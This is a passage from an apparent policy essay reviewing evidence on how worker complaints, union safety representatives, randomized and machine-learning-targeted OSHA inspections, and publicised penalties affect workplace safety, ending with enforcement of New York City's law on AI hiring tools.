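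Recent evidence suggests that most workers don't report violations. In a survey of American retail and food service workers, *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) found that 38% had experienced a violation of pay or similar rules. Of those, 26.5% complained to anyone, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported it to a state or federal agency. Union members complained to government at eight times the rate of other workers. This is only an association, and people may be readier to report a dangerous machine than missing overtime. But differences between unionized and other workplaces are unlikely to explain all of an eightfold gap.

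Fear affects some workers much more than others. In *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, Grittner and Johnson (2020) studied Secure Communities, a programme that required local agencies to send US immigration authorities the fingerprints of people they arrested. Counties joined at different times between 2008 and 2013, so Grittner and Johnson compared complaints to OSHA before and after each county joined, in industries with many Hispanic workers and industries with few. They estimate that the programme cut complaints by at least 18% in an entirely Hispanic workforce relative to one with no Hispanic workers, and that injuries rose by at least 16% on the same comparison.

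OSHA has no role in deportations, but workers had reason to suspect otherwise. In 2005, immigration agents in North Carolina posed as OSHA officials and called construction workers to a mandatory safety meeting, where they arrested those without papers. Complaints from the state's workplaces that had many Hispanic workers then fell sharply.

Grittner and Johnson found no effect of Secure Communities on complaints or injuries at unionised workplaces, which they attribute to unions letting workers complain anonymously. This finding is perhaps the best evidence that a representative can pass on information that frightened people would otherwise withhold. In a later version, *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), they conclude that employers most likely spent less on safety once they expected fewer complaints.

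### Whether complaints lead to the right places

More complaints help inspectors only if they point to real hazards, because an inspector following up a complaint can't inspect another workplace at the same time. Complaints prompted 6,664 of federal OSHA's 30,273 inspections (22%) in the 2025 fiscal year, according to OSHA's *Current Enforcement Summary*.

The most useful comparison comes from GAO's *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* (2004), a report from the audit office of the US Congress that covers inspections in fiscal years 2000 and 2001. Inspectors found serious violations at 50% of the 17,478 workplaces they visited because of a complaint and 46% of the 41,932 they visited on planned inspections. The planned inspections targeted workplaces with high injury and illness rates, so a worker's complaint was about as good a guide to serious violations as OSHA's own statistics. Since so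 many workplaces in both groups had no serious violation, GAO thought OSHA could choose its targets better and get more accurate information from complainants. OSHA replied that many complaints came from construction, where a hazard may be gone before the inspector arrives.

Complaint-led inspections took an average of 29.7 hours, compared with 18.1 for planned ones. Given the share of each that found serious violations, inspectors identified about 17 workplaces with serious violations per 1,000 hours of complaint work and about 26 per 1,000 hours of planned work. On this crude measure, planned inspections were the better use of an inspector's time. An OSHA director told GAO that more of the complaint cases concerned health, where inspectors have to take samples and test them. This takes longer than spotting a visible hazard, such as a scaffold without a guardrail.

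Planned and complaint-led inspections also found somewhat different violations. Scaffolding was the most frequently cited rule on planned inspections but ranked eighteenth on complaint-led ones, and fall protection ranked second on planned inspections but twenty-fifth on complaint-led ones. Respiratory protection ranked higher on complaint-led inspections (second, compared with sixth), as did forklifts and similar vehicles (fifth, compared with seventeenth). Seven of the ten most cited rules were the same on both lists. Part of the difference must reflect the industries that OSHA chose to target, but the differences also fit the idea that workers report hazards that a schedule based on past injuries tends to miss. If so, judging complaints only by their success rate undervalues them.

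How OSHA sorts complaints also matters. In 1979, GAO found that about 80% of the complaints it reviewed did not appear to involve serious hazards or breaches of safety standards. By 2004, OSHA was handling many less serious allegations by phone and fax, which took 1.4 hours on average, and saving its visits for the rest. The two GAO figures measure different things, but this sorting is a likely reason why complaint inspections looked so much better in the later report. Who makes the complaint matters too. An official in one state told GAO that the agency generally inspects only for current employees or their representatives, because people still on the job can describe a hazard more accurately than people who have left.

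Complaints are a less reliable guide to which industries to inspect. GAO found that industries with more injuries generally had more complaint inspections per worker, but with large exceptions. Livestock farming had an injury rate of 9.2 per 100 full-time workers and fabricated metal products had a rate of 11.1, yet metal products had about six times as many complaint inspections per worker. Consistent with this, *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* (Weil and Pyles, 2005) found that, across industries, actual compliance with safety and wage laws explained only a small part of the variation in complaints.

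Grittner and Johnson found that in agriculture, construction and manufacturing, county industries with more serious injuries in one year generally had more complaints in the next. But as the Hispanic share of the workforce rose, injuries went up and complaints went down. An agency that relied on complaints alone would have sent inspectors to the wrong workplaces.

Newer figures comparing complaint-led workplace inspections with planned ones are hard to find, but one study of restaurants suggests that good data can identify unsafe places better than complaints do. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) describes FINDER, a system that used web searches and location data to identify restaurants where people had probably caught food poisoning. In Chicago, 39.4% of the restaurants that officials inspected after a complaint were unsafe. The odds of being unsafe were 1.68 times as high for restaurants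 that FINDER picked. Diners are less able than workers to notice violations, though, because they never see the kitchen and may not connect an illness with the meal that caused it.

### Which steps of detection improve

Of the four steps of detection, representatives most clearly improve presence, by getting inspectors to come. A union win raised the rate of OSHA inspections by roughly a quarter, and nearly all of the increase came through complaints. The invented example of the warehouse picker rests on the assumption that she would call the regulator. The American evidence suggests that most people in her position don't, and that a union makes the call more likely.

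The evidence on whether representatives improve inspectors' access is indirect. Inspectors responding to complaints found more problems with respirators and forklifts, which suggests that workers can direct inspectors to things they might not otherwise look at. None of these researchers measured whether representatives helped inspectors see rooms or files they would have missed. This gap is important because access to files would matter more than access to rooms when inspecting software.

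Representatives may also help inspectors recognise violations, but the evidence for this is weak. It consists of the borderline rise in violations after adjusting for the number of visits and the even weaker results from programmed inspections.

Getting a problem fixed depends heavily on the agency. The election study found only a small, uncertain increase in penalties. Weil's work found shorter deadlines, but its comparisons can't rule out other causes. An audit for the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2023) sampled 30 cases in which a complaint or referral met OSHA's criteria for an inspection but OSHA did not inspect. In 11 of them, the files gave no clear reason. The auditors also found that OSHA did not regularly make sure that employers corrected violations on time. A union representative who is still on site could notice that a violation hasn't been corrected and call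 OSHA again, but the American studies don't measure how often that happens.

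## Whether injuries fall where workers are represented

More inspections and citations help workers only if fewer of them get hurt. In 1999 Britain's Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, wrote that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had "over 50% fewer injuries" than workplaces with no consultation. The figure came from a single study of British factories, and other researchers could not reproduce it from the same survey.

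### The claim that union committees halve injuries

Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) used a 1990 national survey that recorded injuries and safety arrangements at each workplace. They sorted 432 private manufacturing workplaces into eight groups. In one group, managers alone dealt with safety. The others had a representative or some kind of joint committee, and differed mainly in how many of the committee's worker members the unions chose. The economists estimated each group's injury rate, adjusting for size, industry, region and workforce make-up.

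Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, repeated the analysis step by step. These are the two sets of estimates for the main groups, in injuries per 1,000 workers:

| Safety arrangement | Original estimate | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Management alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
| Safety committee, unions choose all worker members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
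| Safety committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Safety committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

The original estimates were already an awkward basis for a claim about unions. Committees with no union-chosen members did almost as well as all-union committees, and mixed committees did worse than either. Reilly, Paci and Holl used the result to argue for committees in non-union workplaces.

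In 2003 the Commission stretched the figure further, writing that organisations with union safety committees had injury rates 50% lower "than average". But the average rate in manufacturing was 5.3, so even the original estimate of 4.9 was only about 8% below it. The study also influenced the 1996 regulations for workers without a union. Officials took from it a figure of 33% fewer injuries where workers had a representative but no committee, and assumed that employers who consulted workers individually would see the same reduction, although the 1990 survey had no data on that.

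In the rerun, the difference between management alone and an all-union committee shrank from 5.7 injuries per 1,000 workers to 0.6, and chance could easily explain the remaining difference. The two samples were almost the same, but Nichols and colleagues had 436 workplaces instead of 432 because the published article did not explain exactly how the workplaces had been sorted.

A small change in the sample could matter this much because the model had 42 variables for 432 workplaces, or about ten workplaces per variable. Two of the eight safety arrangements had only 13 workplaces each, and some industries had fewer than five. In a group that small, one workplace with unusually many injuries can shift the estimate a lot, and because the model adjusts each estimate for all the others, an error in one affects the rest. For example, the estimated injury rate for timber and furniture was 27.5 in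 the original and 12 in the rerun.

Nichols and colleagues then tried a simpler model that used three broad industries instead of 19 and merged all the joint arrangements into one group. It gave 3.4 injuries per 1,000 workers under management alone and 2.9 elsewhere, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a 1998 survey, which used a broader definition of injury, the same approach gave 16.3 under management alone and 0.7 fewer elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

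Cause and effect could also run the other way, since dangerous workplaces may attract unions and in 1990 only unionised workplaces had a legal right to demand a safety committee. To address this, Nichols and colleagues replaced each workplace's actual arrangement in the 1998 data with one predicted from its other characteristics. The estimated injury rates became 36 per 1,000 under management alone and 26 with joint arrangements. This change of method raised the estimated benefit of joint arrangements in the same survey from 4% to 28%. Both new rates were also far above the 16 per 1,000 that manufacturing workplaces had actually reported.

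Nichols and colleagues concluded only that employers should not leave safety to management alone, and the evidence for even that is modest. Most of their estimates support it, but Fenn and Ashby, who also analysed the 1998 survey, found more reported injuries and illnesses where there were unions and joint arrangements.

### How better reporting can hide a fall in injuries

Almost all of this research counts recorded injuries, which can rise because a representative gets more of them reported. Fenn and Ashby's result could therefore come from this "reporting effect" rather than from unions making work more dangerous.

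Suppose a warehouse with 1,000 workers gains a safety representative who makes the work 20% safer. Before she arrives, workers report all their serious injuries but only a fifth of their minor ones, because they worry about what a supervisor will think. Afterwards they report half of the minor ones.

| Invented figures for one year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries that happen | 10 | 8 |
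| Minor injuries that happen | 90 | 72 |
| Share of minor injuries reported | 20% | 50% |
| All injuries that happen | 100 | 80 |
| All injuries on record | 28 | 44 |

The warehouse has become safer, but its recorded injuries have risen 57%. An employer could cite the increase as evidence that the representative has failed.

Employers also have reasons to leave injuries off the record, such as lower insurance premiums and fewer inspections. Researchers can try to avoid this problem by looking at injuries that are hard to hide, such as serious ones. In the invented warehouse, the actual and recorded numbers of serious injuries both fell from 10 to 8.

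### Coal mines

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, used this approach to compare union and non-union mines among more than 2,600 underground coal mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. She used four measures, ranked by how easily an injury could go unrecorded. Deaths are almost impossible to hide. "Traumatic" injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, are visible and come from a single accident. Non-traumatic injuries include strains that build up over months, and it is often hard to prove that work caused them.

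| Measure | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Non-traumatic injuries | about 35% more |
| All injuries | about 15% more |
| Traumatic injuries | about 24% fewer (95% confidence interval 14% to 32%) |
| Deaths | about 65% fewer (95% confidence interval 29% to 83%) |

Union mines compare better on injuries that are harder to hide, as one would expect if they were both safer and more likely to report injuries. The estimate for deaths is imprecise because there were only 353 across all the mines in 18 years. The rise in total injuries became too small to distinguish from chance when Morantz added confidential data on each mine's geology and finances.

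A back strain from months of fast lifting is a non-traumatic injury, so the official record is least reliable for the kind of harm the warehouse picker suspects. Her representative could easily find that recorded back injuries rose after people started asking about them.

Union mines may also differ from non-union ones in ways that Morantz could not measure, such as the age and experience of their miners. National survey data suggest that union miners were older, but some research finds that older workers are more likely to die in accidents, so age probably doesn't explain the lower death rate at union mines. If dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, as most researchers believe, her estimates understate the benefit.

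A stricter test is to follow mines that gained or lost a union. In the 164 that did, traumatic injuries were only about 10% lower in the union years, a difference that could be due to chance, although deaths were still about 60% lower. Morantz gives this test little weight because more than half of these mines had also gone through a major upheaval around the same time, such as a change of owner or a long closure. Her objection is reasonable, but it means the main result depends on comparisons between different mines.

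In the largest quarter of mines, union mines had about 30% fewer traumatic injuries than non-union ones, while the smaller half showed no clear difference. The gap was small until 1998 and more than 30% afterwards. Morantz thinks the most likely explanation is that the United Mine Workers of America, the main miners' union, needed years to train enough people to use their powers well. Studies of the 1970s, when the union was often on strike and had less training in place, found no safety benefit.

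More frequent government inspection is a less likely explanation. Federal inspectors spent more time at union mines, but that difference was smallest at large mines, where the safety gap was widest. The union's own safety committees are another possible explanation. They carried out independent inspections, accompanied federal inspectors and trained miners. Under the union's contract with a major employers' association, they could also shut down a hazardous section of a mine. Of the workplaces in this research, these mines come closest to having a strong inspection right, but the committees did so many other things that nobody can say how much their inspections contributed.

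### What workers report about themselves

Donado (2013), in *Why Do Unionized Workers Have More Nonfatal Occupational Injuries?*, found that union members still report more injuries than other workers when researchers ask them directly, so under-reporting does not fully explain their excess of minor injuries. He used a long-running survey of Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. Between 1988 and 2000, interviewers asked them in private, without their employers' involvement, whether they had had a work injury or illness since the last interview. About 10.5% of union members said yes, compared with 5.5% of other workers.

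Much of this gap comes from differences between union and non-union workers and between their jobs. After adjusting for industry, occupation, health and many other characteristics, Donado estimated that union members were 57% more likely to have been injured. When he compared the same people during their union and non-union years, the figure fell to 34%.

Union members may be better at recognising that work caused an injury, since unions teach people about hazards. Donado tested this by looking at more serious injuries, which anyone would recognise. The gap should have shrunk if recognition explained it, but it was 70% for injuries that kept people off work for at least five days and 47% for those that kept them off for at least 60 days. He concedes that the test is imperfect, because a union member may be able to take more time off for the same injury.

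Job changes are probably a better explanation. People often join a union by moving to a new employer, and the new job may be more dangerous. Among people who stayed with the same employer, the gap was only borderline significant. When Donado looked at manual workers and office workers separately, he could no longer distinguish it from zero, though the smaller samples may be partly responsible. He also suggests that people take more risks once they feel protected, which his data neither confirm nor rule out. Overall, he concludes that unions' effect in reducing non-fatal injuries is "at best insignificant".

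Donado's results therefore make it less likely that the reporting effect is the whole explanation, but they don't show that unions cause injuries. They fit a pattern he found in 25 earlier studies, where 27 of 32 estimates linked unions to more non-fatal injuries and only one showed a statistically significant decrease. Most estimates for workplace deaths linked unions to fewer deaths. The Scholars Strategy Network, which publishes summaries of academic research, describes a similar result for US states, where each extra percentage point of union membership went with a 2.8% lower rate of workplace deaths. However, states with strong unions differ from other states in many ways.

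Donado calculated that if unions turn some would-be deaths into injuries, this adds very little to the number of non-fatal injuries. The United States had about 850 non-fatal injuries for every workplace death, so even if unions prevented 40% of deaths and all of those workers were injured instead, non-fatal injuries would rise by less than 0.1%.

### Construction in Ontario

Researchers at Canada's Institute for Work & Health have twice used compensation claims to compare union and non-union construction firms in Ontario. *Protecting construction worker health and safety in Ontario, Canada* (Amick, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2015) covered more than 44,000 firms from 2006 to 2012. Union firms had 14% fewer claims for injuries that cost a worker time off, but 28% more claims for injuries that didn't, so their total claims were 13% higher. This pattern is similar to that in the invented warehouse.

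Robson, Landsman and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 2012 to 2018 in *Unionisation and injury risk in construction*. The institute reported in *Union firms have lower lost-time claim rates, study in ICI construction confirms* (2021) that union firms in the study had 25% fewer claims for injuries with time off and 16% fewer for severe injuries. The difference was largest, at 44%, in firms with at least 50 full-time workers, and there was no difference in firms with fewer than five.

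In the replication, the union firms did not have more claims for injuries without time off. Robson and colleagues attribute this partly to having refined their method, according to FORRT's *Protecting Construction Worker Health and Safety in Ontario, Canada*, an entry in a catalogue of replication studies. The first team's method of analysis may therefore explain some of the earlier evidence for a reporting effect.

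The smaller difference for severe injuries is also puzzling. If fuller reporting by union firms were the only distortion, severe injuries should show the largest fall, because they are the hardest to leave unreported. Perhaps union firms are also better at finding light duties for injured workers, which would cut claims for time off without preventing any injuries. Or the two figures may differ by chance.

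The Ontario Construction Secretariat, which represents the unionised part of the industry, paid for both studies. That is a reason for some caution, although the first reported higher total claims in union firms, a result this sponsor is unlikely to have wanted. Neither comparison followed firms as they gained or lost a union, and the second had too few deaths to analyse.

### Close elections again

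Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2022), in *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety*, used close union elections, as Sojourner and Yang did, but measured injuries instead of inspections. They found no detectable effect on the average rate of recorded injuries and illnesses.

They did find that a union win lowered rates at the low end of the range, below two cases per 100 full-time workers a year, most clearly in manufacturing and where the union represented a larger group. Unions therefore seem to have made some fairly safe workplaces safer but done little for the most dangerous ones, which fits the pattern in the British chemicals industry.

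The lack of an average effect is hard to interpret because OSHA collected the injury rates from employers' own records. If a union made work safer but also increased injury reporting, the two effects could cancel out. Morantz could separate them by looking at deaths and fractures, but an overall case rate combines every kind of injury.

Comparing plants where the union won a vote with plants where it lost also misses any change that happens at both. In an earlier working paper, *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety* (2017), the same three economists followed manufacturing plants for several years before and after a union vote. They counted injuries and illnesses that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer. Where the union won, the rate fell from 8.76 per 100 full-time workers in the year of the vote to 5.67 five years later. The rate also fell where the union lost, and Li and colleagues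 suggest that the threat of a union had made employers improve safety, whatever the result.

That could well be true, and the possibility of an inspection might have a similar effect on employers. But every plant in the sample had held a vote, so a general fall in manufacturing injuries would look much the same as an effect of the votes. The best evidence against a general fall is that injury rates had been fairly stable before the votes.

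### How much of this is due to inspection

Like the research on OSHA inspections, these comparisons mostly measure what a union adds, since the non-union workers usually had some safety rights too. In Ontario, a construction project with more than five workers must have a worker safety representative, according to a lawyer's summary in Canadian HR Reporter's *How does unionization make a difference with workplace safety?*. The 25% difference there is therefore mostly between having a representative with a union and having one without. None of these studies compares workplaces that have an inspection right with similar ones that lack it.

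The British survey is slightly more relevant because it identified 49 workplaces that had a worker representative but no committee. Nichols and colleagues found no reliable difference in injuries between these and workplaces where management acted alone. But the survey recorded only whether a representative existed, not how often they inspected the workplace, if at all.

WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, reviewed research from several countries and found it "difficult to ascribe a causal relationship" between worker participation in general and injuries. It bases its case for representation instead on interviews, case studies and the argument that representatives improve how employers manage safety, which should then reduce harm. A Dutch study in the review found that participation had some positive effect on safety but that the effect "appears to be marginal". Even this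 cautious review cites Reilly, Paci and Holl without mentioning that their result failed to replicate.

Some of the review's case studies are more directly about inspection. In Queensland's coal mines, the miners' union appoints safety representatives who cover many sites and can stop dangerous work. Researchers found that these representatives and government mining inspectors identified similar risks. This suggests that trained workers can recognise hazards about as well as officials, at least in an industry they know, but it doesn't show that injuries fell as a result.

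Britain also came close to testing worker inspection outside the usual union structure. From 2001 to 2003, nine union-recruited advisers inspected and advised 88 employers, most of them small. Employers were generally positive, and several wanted the visits to continue. But taking part was voluntary, so the worst employers could stay out, and employers' approval is weak evidence that the visits prevented injuries.

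The safety benefit of an inspection right by itself is therefore unknown. A government could measure it by introducing the right in some regions first and comparing deaths, fractures and hospital admissions there with those in regions still waiting for it. Comparing all reported injuries could make an effective right look like a failure, because the right might also lead workers to report more of their injuries.

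## What labour inspectorates find on their own

Researchers have tested state inspection far more rigorously than worker inspection, because two American agencies chose some of the workplaces they visited by lottery. Without a lottery, the effect of an inspection is hard to measure, because inspectors often go where people have recently been hurt, and injury rates tend to fall after a bad year whether or not anyone visits. With a lottery, any later difference in injuries between visited and unvisited workplaces is probably due to the inspections.

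### Inspections by lottery

Between 1996 and 2006, California's state safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that the agency had not picked, matching them by industry, region and size. All the firms had a single site and at least ten employees. The inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury claim costs. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the team studied.

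The three economists counted workers' compensation claims instead of the injuries recorded in the logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so a visit can have the same effect on reporting as a union.

The California results give little support to critics' claim that OSHA kills jobs. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimated effect on employment ranged from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. The estimate for sales was much less precise and is consistent with a loss of 8%.

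Calling the study "randomized" slightly overstates its design. Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. Reviewers at the US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate".

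From 1999 to 2014, the federal Site-Specific Targeting plan, run by OSHA, ranked larger workplaces in hazardous industries by their reported injury rates. Each year OSHA put about 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on a list, software chose at random which ones it should visit, so the federal version came closer to a clinical trial. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses the random selections from 2001 to 2010 to estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) over five years, a fall of 9%.

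The main preregistered result was weaker. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the charity that funded the work, reports that being selected by lottery for inspection cut serious injuries by 3%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. At workplaces that OSHA actually visited, inspection cut serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection.

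The 4% and 9% estimates differ partly because, within the next three years, OSHA also inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery. This made the two groups more alike and hid some of the benefit. The 9% figure is adjusted for this and the 4% figure is not, but the adjustment is difficult because the extra inspections came later than the original ones. The true effect is probably between the two. Even 0.8 fewer injuries would be worth about $43,000 at the researchers' estimate of what a serious injury costs society, and an inspection cost OSHA roughly $3,400. Neither amount includes what the employer spends on repairs.

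Li and Singleton (2017), two economists from the union election research, reported a larger effect from the same programme. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, they compared workplaces whose injury rates were just high enough for the primary list with those that just missed it. The first group was about 23 percentage points more likely to get a planned inspection. Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection reduced injuries leading to time off, restricted duties or a transfer by about 20% in the following year. They found no clear effect on the total injury rate or in later years.

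Workplaces near the cutoff also provide a rare measure of what inspectors find. At these workplaces, a planned inspection led to about five more citations and $6,156 more in penalties. The estimated fall in injuries was larger at union workplaces than at others, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the effects differed.

A regulator might also protect workers at places it never visits, if the prospect of a visit makes employers more careful. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect at uninspected workplaces just above the cutoff and found injury rates no lower than at workplaces just below it. But OSHA did not tell employers they were on the list until an inspector arrived, so they had little reason to react. A threat that employers knew about could do more to reduce injuries.

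### Choosing workplaces with better data

Past injuries are a crude guide to where an inspector should go next. Li and Singleton found that workplaces above the cutoff for OSHA's inspection plan averaged 19.1 qualifying injuries per 100 full-time workers in the year that put them there, but only 9.5 four years later. OSHA had inspected fewer than a third of them under the plan, so most of the fall must have other causes, one being that many had started from an unusually bad year.

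A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank, argued that ranking firms by injury rate sends OSHA to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that turn out to comply fully. The ranking also misses firms that under-report injuries and firms whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone.

Johnson and colleagues tested whether machine learning could better choose which workplaces to inspect. They trained one model to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. Both models used past injuries, hours worked, industry, location and a credit score, among other things. The models also used whether a complaint had led OSHA to inspect the workplace in the previous three years, so workers' reports influenced the predictions. The researchers trained the models on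 half of the lottery sample, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

One study estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Choosing those where a model predicted the most injuries would have worked nearly as well, and would be easier to explain to employers. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade studied. The benefits were similar when the models used only data available to OSHA at the time.

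These are simulations, and OSHA has not tried the method in the field. The models learned from injury figures that employers reported, so a firm that hides its injuries could still escape attention. The survey that collected those figures covered only hazardous industries and, for most of the period, only workplaces with at least 40 employees. Better targeting would improve only the inspections that OSHA plans itself, which were about half of the total in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agencies Show No Signs of Relaxing Enforcement for 2026* (2025). Johnson, Levine and Toffel acknowledge in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that "black box" predictions raise questions of transparency and fairness.

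New hazards are even harder for such a model to detect. Any harm from the software that sets the warehouse picker's pace would not show up in injury data until people had been hurt, but the picker might notice the faster pace on the first day.

### Publicising violations

A regulator can also increase the effect of each inspection by telling other employers about it. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce these cutoffs. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff.

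After a press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. They also had fewer accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection. By comparison, earlier research found that an inspection cut later violations at the inspected workplace itself by 28% to 48%.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release. In a 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson had put the number at 40 or more and described this as a conservative estimate. The number clearly depends on the method of calculation, but even at 40, a press release would achieve a great deal for the effort it takes.

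However, *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) explains that the improvement appeared only in areas where unions were strong, although the workplace itself did not need to have one. Johnson interprets this as a sign that employers fear how workers will respond to bad publicity, and that workers with more bargaining power can use the news to demand safer conditions. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) added that the effect was larger where local newspapers were strong. Publicity, a regulator's cheapest tool, therefore seems to depend on workers who can act on what the regulator publishes, even if they never inspect anything themselves.

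### How many inspectors there are

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, has suggested one labour inspector per 10,000 workers in industrialised market economies, according to ETUI, the European trade unions' research institute. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* reported in February 2026 that the United States has one OSHA inspector per 84,000 workers. It would need more than eight times as many inspectors to meet the benchmark.

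Britain does better but also falls well short. The minister Timms (2025) told Parliament in *Health and Safety Executive* that HSE had 899 full-time-equivalent inspectors at the end of October 2025, including trainees and managers. Of these, 666 were in the grades that carry out inspections and investigations. Great Britain has roughly 33 million people in work, so there is about one inspector of any grade per 37,000 workers, or one per 50,000 counting only the 666. Local councils also inspect many shops, offices and warehouses, so true coverage is somewhat better.

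These comparisons are rough because labour inspectors in many countries also check wages, contracts and working hours, while HSE and OSHA deal mainly with health and safety. The counts can also vary a lot. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, counts 5 OSHA inspectors per million workers, or one per 200,000, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*. That figure probably leaves out state agencies' inspectors. By the federation's numbers, OSHA could inspect each workplace once every 191 years.

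The United States has lost workplace safety inspectors and is carrying out fewer inspections. Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026) cites a report by the Labor Department's internal watchdog that OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) cites a letter from six senators that inspections between April and September fell from 29,229 in 2024 to 23,531 in 2025. Those totals are too high for federal OSHA alone and presumably include the state agencies. David Keeling, the head of OSHA, said in February that he wanted to fill 180 vacancies.

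A shortage of inspectors doesn't necessarily make a country dangerous. Britain has only about a quarter of the inspectors that the ILO benchmark implies, yet HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* (2026) ranks it among the safest places to work in a comparison with 35 other countries. Safety also depends on the mix of industries and on many things that employers do without an inspector present. But so few inspectors can't visit most workplaces in any one year.

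### What representatives could add

According to Johnson's draft, federal and state agencies carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2016 and were responsible for about 8 million workplaces. That is roughly 0.9 inspections per 100 workplaces. If we assume, for illustration, that hazards are spread evenly and that an inspector has a 60% chance of spotting any given hazard on a visit, the agencies would detect about 0.5% of hazards a year (0.9% × 60%).

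Suppose that 20% of workplaces have a safety representative who notices half the hazards there and gets the employer to act on half of those. Representatives then deal with 5% of all hazards (20% × 50% × 50%). Representatives and the regulator together deal with about 5.5%, allowing for a small overlap.

That figure depends heavily on where the representatives are. In British chemicals plants, representation was most developed where managers already ran safety well. If the represented workplaces held 5% of all hazards instead of 20%, the representatives' share would fall to about 1.3%.

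Targeting, by contrast, increases the share of hazards that inspectors find. Workplaces on OSHA's primary list reported 12.8 injuries leading to time off, restricted duties or a transfer per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. If inspectors went only to workplaces with five times the average number of hazards, the share they find would rise from 0.5% to 2.7%.

| Illustrative share of hazards dealt with in a year | Regulator | Representatives | Together |
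|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards spread evenly | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Representatives cluster in safe workplaces | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Regulator targets dangerous workplaces | 2.7% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Both | 2.7% | 1.3% | 3.9% |

With both clustering and targeting, the regulator finds about twice as much as the representatives do. The representatives still add something, but far less than in the first row.

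Hiring more inspectors could also close much of the gap without giving powers to workers. If the United States met the ILO benchmark and inspections rose in proportion, the regulator's share in the first row would go from 0.5% to about 4.5%, close to what the representatives achieve. This would require a more than eightfold increase in inspectors at an agency that has recently been shrinking.

The least certain numbers are the share of problems a representative notices and the share of those that get fixed. If both were a quarter instead of a half, the representatives' share would be 1.3% even without clustering. The calculation also leaves out their effect on the regulator, although the American evidence suggests that unions contribute most clearly by making complaints that bring inspectors in. It also overstates the regulator's effect by assuming that employers fix everything an inspector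 spots.

### How regulators have done with algorithms

All of this evidence comes from conventional workplace hazards, and an inspector who can recognise an unguarded machine may not recognise a biased hiring tool. An early test is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers who use such software must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

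In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's first two years of enforcement. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the auditors found 17 potential ones.

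The auditors identified only "potential" breaches, so some of the 17 might turn out not to be breaches. But even if half of them did, the city would have missed most of the problems at companies it had already reviewed. Its officials had looked at these companies and failed to recognise what was wrong, so sending them to more companies would not have helped.

The comparison doesn't show that affected people would have done better, because the auditors were officials too. If anything, it supports the case for a well-run regulator, since a second public body found far more without job applicants having any new right.

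Better reviewers might still miss employers that hide their use of AI. The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. From the outside, an employer that hides its hiring software looks like one that has none. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. Someone inside the company could find out more easily, but applicants don't work there yet and have no safety representative.

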